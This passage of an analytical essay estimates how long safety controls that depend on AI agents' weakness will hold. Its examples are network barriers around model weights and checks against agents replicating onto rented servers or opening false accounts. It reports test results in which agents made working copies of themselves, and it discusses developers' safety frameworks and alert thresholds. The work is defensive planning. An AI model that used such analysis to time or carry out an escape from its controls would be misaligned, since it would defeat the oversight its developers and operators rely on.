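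For the 20 known companies alone, the risk stays below 10% if the agent passes fewer than about 1.5% of calls. The middle estimate of the pass rate is 1%, so there may be a small margin, but the high estimate is far above that limit. To show from failures alone that the pass rate is below 1.5%, the testers would need about 200 failures in a row, preferably with a better scaffold.

The possibility that some company does not phone adds about 7 percentage points to the risk by itself, which is most of what the planner is willing to accept. Testing the agent on phone calls cannot reduce this, even if the agent fails 200 times. The planner should first check whether such a company exists, which would probably also cost less than the extra tests.

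## How long the margin lasts

A safety margin is measured against the agents available on the day of the test. Suppose a company relies on its internal network to keep agents away from the machines that hold its model's weights. Getting through the network would take a skilled person about 216 hours, and today's agents can complete software tasks that take a person about 27 hours. The company has an eightfold margin, but it also needs to know how many months it has to build a better control.

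### Converting difficulty into months

METR tracks agents' progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person.

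In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

If agents must handle tasks R times longer than they can now to defeat a control, and horizons double every D months, the margin lasts

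T = D × log₂ R months.

An eightfold margin lasts three doublings, or about 11 months at the November rate. It would last 21 months at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months. UK AISI found that the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks up to mid-2025 was roughly eight months, which it described as an upper bound.

| Margin in task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 8 months |
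|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 7 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 8 times | 11 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| 32 times | 18 months | 35 months | 40 months |

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is risky because growth could speed up or slow down. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing. In November horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The slowdown may still come, but a planner who kept using the seven-month doubling time this year would have estimated every margin at nearly twice its actual length.

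### What the conversion assumes

METR's tasks are unlike much of what an agent would have to do to replicate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. By contrast, an agent phoning a hosting company would have to deal with a suspicious person who may end the call after one bad answer. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about AI's wider effects. That conclusion is too strong for a step such as installing a model on a rented server, which resembles METR's tasks quite closely.

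The recent speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and software can check the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

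The 3.6-month rate is probably too fast for many controls, but it isn't a safe upper limit. The models that failed the UK institute's identity check needed better image generation, which a software benchmark does not measure. Where possible, a planner should run the same test on several generations of models and estimate a rate for that task.

Another problem is that METR defines the horizon at a 50% success rate, and very few controls fail at exactly that rate. As a rough guide, suppose the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. On a task eight times longer than its horizon, an agent then has odds of 1 to 8, or an 11% chance. If the company's network lets the agent fail and retry up to a hundred times, it will almost certainly get through now, and there is no 11-month margin. A control that fails once agents succeed 1% of the time fails about 6.6 horizon doublings before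 they reach 50%, which is nearly two years earlier at the November rate.

For other controls, a 50% success rate is too low, because an agent that has to chain many such tasks without a mistake needs much better odds on each one. Reaching 80% takes two more doublings, or about seven months.

Models can also overcome a particular obstacle much faster than the average rate of progress suggests. In the Palisade tests, the share of runs ending in a working copy rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. Under the same rough rule, nine months of progress at the November rate would have raised 6% to only about 27%. The 6% came from two successes in 36 runs, so the comparison is imprecise, but the gap is large. The earlier model may have lacked one or two skills needed for all the steps after the break-in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists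 as a limitation the chance that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

### Why the margin is getting harder to measure

Capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to the full title of METR's November update. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. The expanded set that METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Once an agent passes nearly all the short tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on its results on a few dozen long ones.

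The estimates then become very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, mentions a model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold difference that equals about 13 months of progress at the November rate. A company that claimed an eightfold margin over such a model might have almost none left, or far more than it thought.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the November rate, agents with a 27-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in under a month. The new tasks would still be useful then because agents would fail many of them, but within about eight months agents would pass four in five.

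Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so a tester can no longer tell whether a task is fair by checking whether an expert outperforms the model.

The meaning of a given horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In early 2026 a METR researcher, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks then in METR's set, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to show it. The November figure of 27 hours does not refute that guess, because it comes from a harder set. A planner who compares horizons from different sets could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the agents.

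This matters more for inability arguments than for most uses of benchmarks. A company choosing a coding assistant only needs to know which model is better, but one relying on agents' weakness needs an upper limit on what they can do, and the tests that can provide that limit are running out.

### Stronger models inside companies, weaker ones everywhere

Outsiders mostly test public models, but a developer's unreleased models are the first agents to challenge its own controls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. METR saw their benchmark scores, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the models itself.

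Leaving out internal models can hide a change in the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. With the internal models added, the faster rate seems to have lasted.

Open-weight models reach the same level later, but their developers can't recall them. UK AISI's December 2025 report estimated that they trail the best closed models by four to eight months, and said the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. Those figures come from general benchmarks, so the lag in replication skills could differ. At the November rate, a lag of four to eight months means a horizon about two to five times shorter than that of the best closed models.

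An eightfold margin measured on public models therefore runs out on three different dates. The table assumes that every group improves at the November rate and that a developer's internal models are four months ahead. The four-month figure is invented.

| Models | When they use up the margin | Who can still switch off a misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, inside a developer | 7 months | The developer, if it notices |
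| Best public models | 11 months | The developer, by refusing requests |
| Best open-weight models | 15 to 19 months | Whoever controls each machine |

A developer guarding its own weights should use the first date. A bank faces the public models first, and has a few extra months before agents that no developer can cut off have the same skills. But the bank shouldn't rely on the last date alone, because an agent running on a closed model can also open a false account.

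### How developers' frameworks use the margin

AI companies publish safety frameworks that are meant to make them act before the margin runs out. The frameworks usually set an alert threshold, a level of capability below the dangerous one. If a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards or stop.

How far the alert must be set below the dangerous level depends on how often the company tests and how long it needs to respond. Suppose tests are six months apart and new safeguards take three months to install. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert at one test, and agents then have nine months to improve before the safeguards are in place. That is two and a half doublings at the November rate, so the alert has to be set at tasks about 5.7 times shorter than the dangerous ones. At the old seven-month rate, a gap of 2.4 times would have been enough. Agents would now close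 that gap in under five months, before the next test.

Anthropic, for example, has changed how it uses this margin. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's framework, from 2023, matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. That version also called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were ready. Only the first of these conditions, an inability argument with a margin, depends on the model being weak.

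In 2025 AI companies began to base their safety arguments on safeguards instead of on their models' weakness. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said until that spring that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Within about three months, all four said that their best models might have them. Their safety claims then depended on filters meant to block harmful answers and security meant to keep criminals from stealing the weights. The post describes some of the filters as adequate but questions most of the security claims.

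The companies' plans for more capable models differed a good deal at the time:

| Developer | Planned security for stronger models, 2025 | Planned response to misaligned models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against states, by the time AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | A written case for safety, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL4, once AI can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | A sound general plan with little detail |
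| OpenAI | A higher standard, still to be written | Safeguards, with an ambiguous trigger |

The judgements in the last column are the blog's. All three frameworks also left room to relax safeguards, or not to adopt them, if competitors lacked similar ones.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, in force since July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports with rules for external review. The August report covered February to July. If the next one also covers six months and agents' horizons grow at the November rate, they will more than triple between the two reports.

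Replication has become less prominent in these frameworks. Google DeepMind's first version, in 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, and Anthropic's 2023 policy used replication tasks as a warning sign. By April 2025 OpenAI listed replication as a research subject instead of a formally tracked risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Replication skills could still count as evidence about autonomy, but banks and cloud companies should not expect developers to warn them under these frameworks when agents can pass their checks.

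### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed in July

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of AI research. It matters for every contingent control because faster research shortens the time that any given margin lasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says its models don't seem close to that. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

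In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR had access to the full, private report and calculated that its figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

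The two halves of that judgement are compatible, because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level so that it can cross the threshold while risk is low. But it is hard to tell when a company has crossed it. Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference gives a company a lot of discretion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

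Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Ord argues that the Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may well be true, but readers would have to rely on evidence they can't see. As an illustration, if the old doubling time was seven months, it would fall to five months on Ord's figure and three and a half on METR's. An eightfold margin would then last 15 months on Ord's figure and 10 and a half on METR's.

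The margin could be even shorter if progress keeps accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent that acceleration in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, three doublings would take under nine months instead of 11. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the process could compound very quickly. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

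On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because by the time test scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic has published few of the forecasts. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and argued that the missing details could help other companies go faster.

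The review covered the models of 15 July but came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. Agents' horizons double in about that time. METR's earlier study of four companies had a similar delay, with evidence collection ending in mid-March and publication in May. Careful outside review is worth having, but an alert threshold has to allow for the months it takes.

### What a contingent control should carry

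Anyone who relies on a control that depends on AI weakness should record when the evidence for that control expires, what would show that it is failing before then, and what will replace it.

The company with the internal network can calculate when its test result expires. Its best estimate of the margin is eightfold, but horizons are so uncertain that it uses a cautious estimate of fourfold, which lasts about seven months. Installing the replacement takes three months, so the result expires after four. If the agents inside the network are unreleased models four months ahead of the public models it tested, there is no time left, and the company should start on the replacement immediately.

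The company should stop counting the control as protection on the expiry date unless a new test has renewed it. This default matters because the people responsible for renewing it are usually busy, and an old test result looks as reassuring as a new one.

A warning sign has to appear before the control fails. An agent getting halfway through a copy of the network without help, or completing the whole route with a written guide, could give several months' notice. An agent reaching the weights is too late a sign to be useful. The company should name the person who watches for the sign and decide beforehand what that person may do without asking.

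General benchmarks give warning when agents start to pass tasks they used to fail, so they give little once agents can do nearly all of the tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, reports that agents could already do nearly everything on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with noticeably less confidence.

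Ideally, the replacement should be structurally robust. Here, the company might remove the connection between the office network and the machines that hold the weights. It should build and try out the replacement before the old control expires. If the only replacement is a harder test of the same skill, that test will also need an expiry date.

### False alarms and other costs

Frequent testing is expensive. If a company had 40 contingent controls and each test cost $50,000, retesting them all every four months would cost $6 million a year. Most of the tests would find nothing. Naam's evidence suggests that for messy real-world tasks many of the expiry dates would also be too early, so the company would replace controls that had years left.

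Warning signs produce false alarms too. Suppose a control has a 10% chance of becoming inadequate in a given quarter, and the warning sign appears 90% of the time when the control is becoming inadequate and 20% of the time when it isn't. Two in three alarms will be false, so the response should start with a small step, such as a new test within a week or a temporary cut in the agent's permissions.

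Replacements also have drawbacks that do not appear in a security budget, such as slower work and less privacy for customers. A company that is alone in accepting these drawbacks may lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

An expiry date might make people less careful. Staff who read "valid until April" may stop watching until then, although a single discovery could defeat the control next week. The date is only the latest anyone should rely on the old test, and the warning sign is for the months before it.

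These objections are good reasons to set expiry dates only for controls whose failure would be worse than the burden of testing them. If a failure could put copies of an agent beyond anyone's control, even many false alarms would do little harm by comparison.

Companies may also respond to repeated harmless alarms by moving the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes. Some revisions are necessary, because early thresholds were guesses and a bad one wastes effort. But if a company can postpone an expiry date after the warning sign has appeared, the date does not bind it, so someone outside the company should have to agree to any postponement at that stage.
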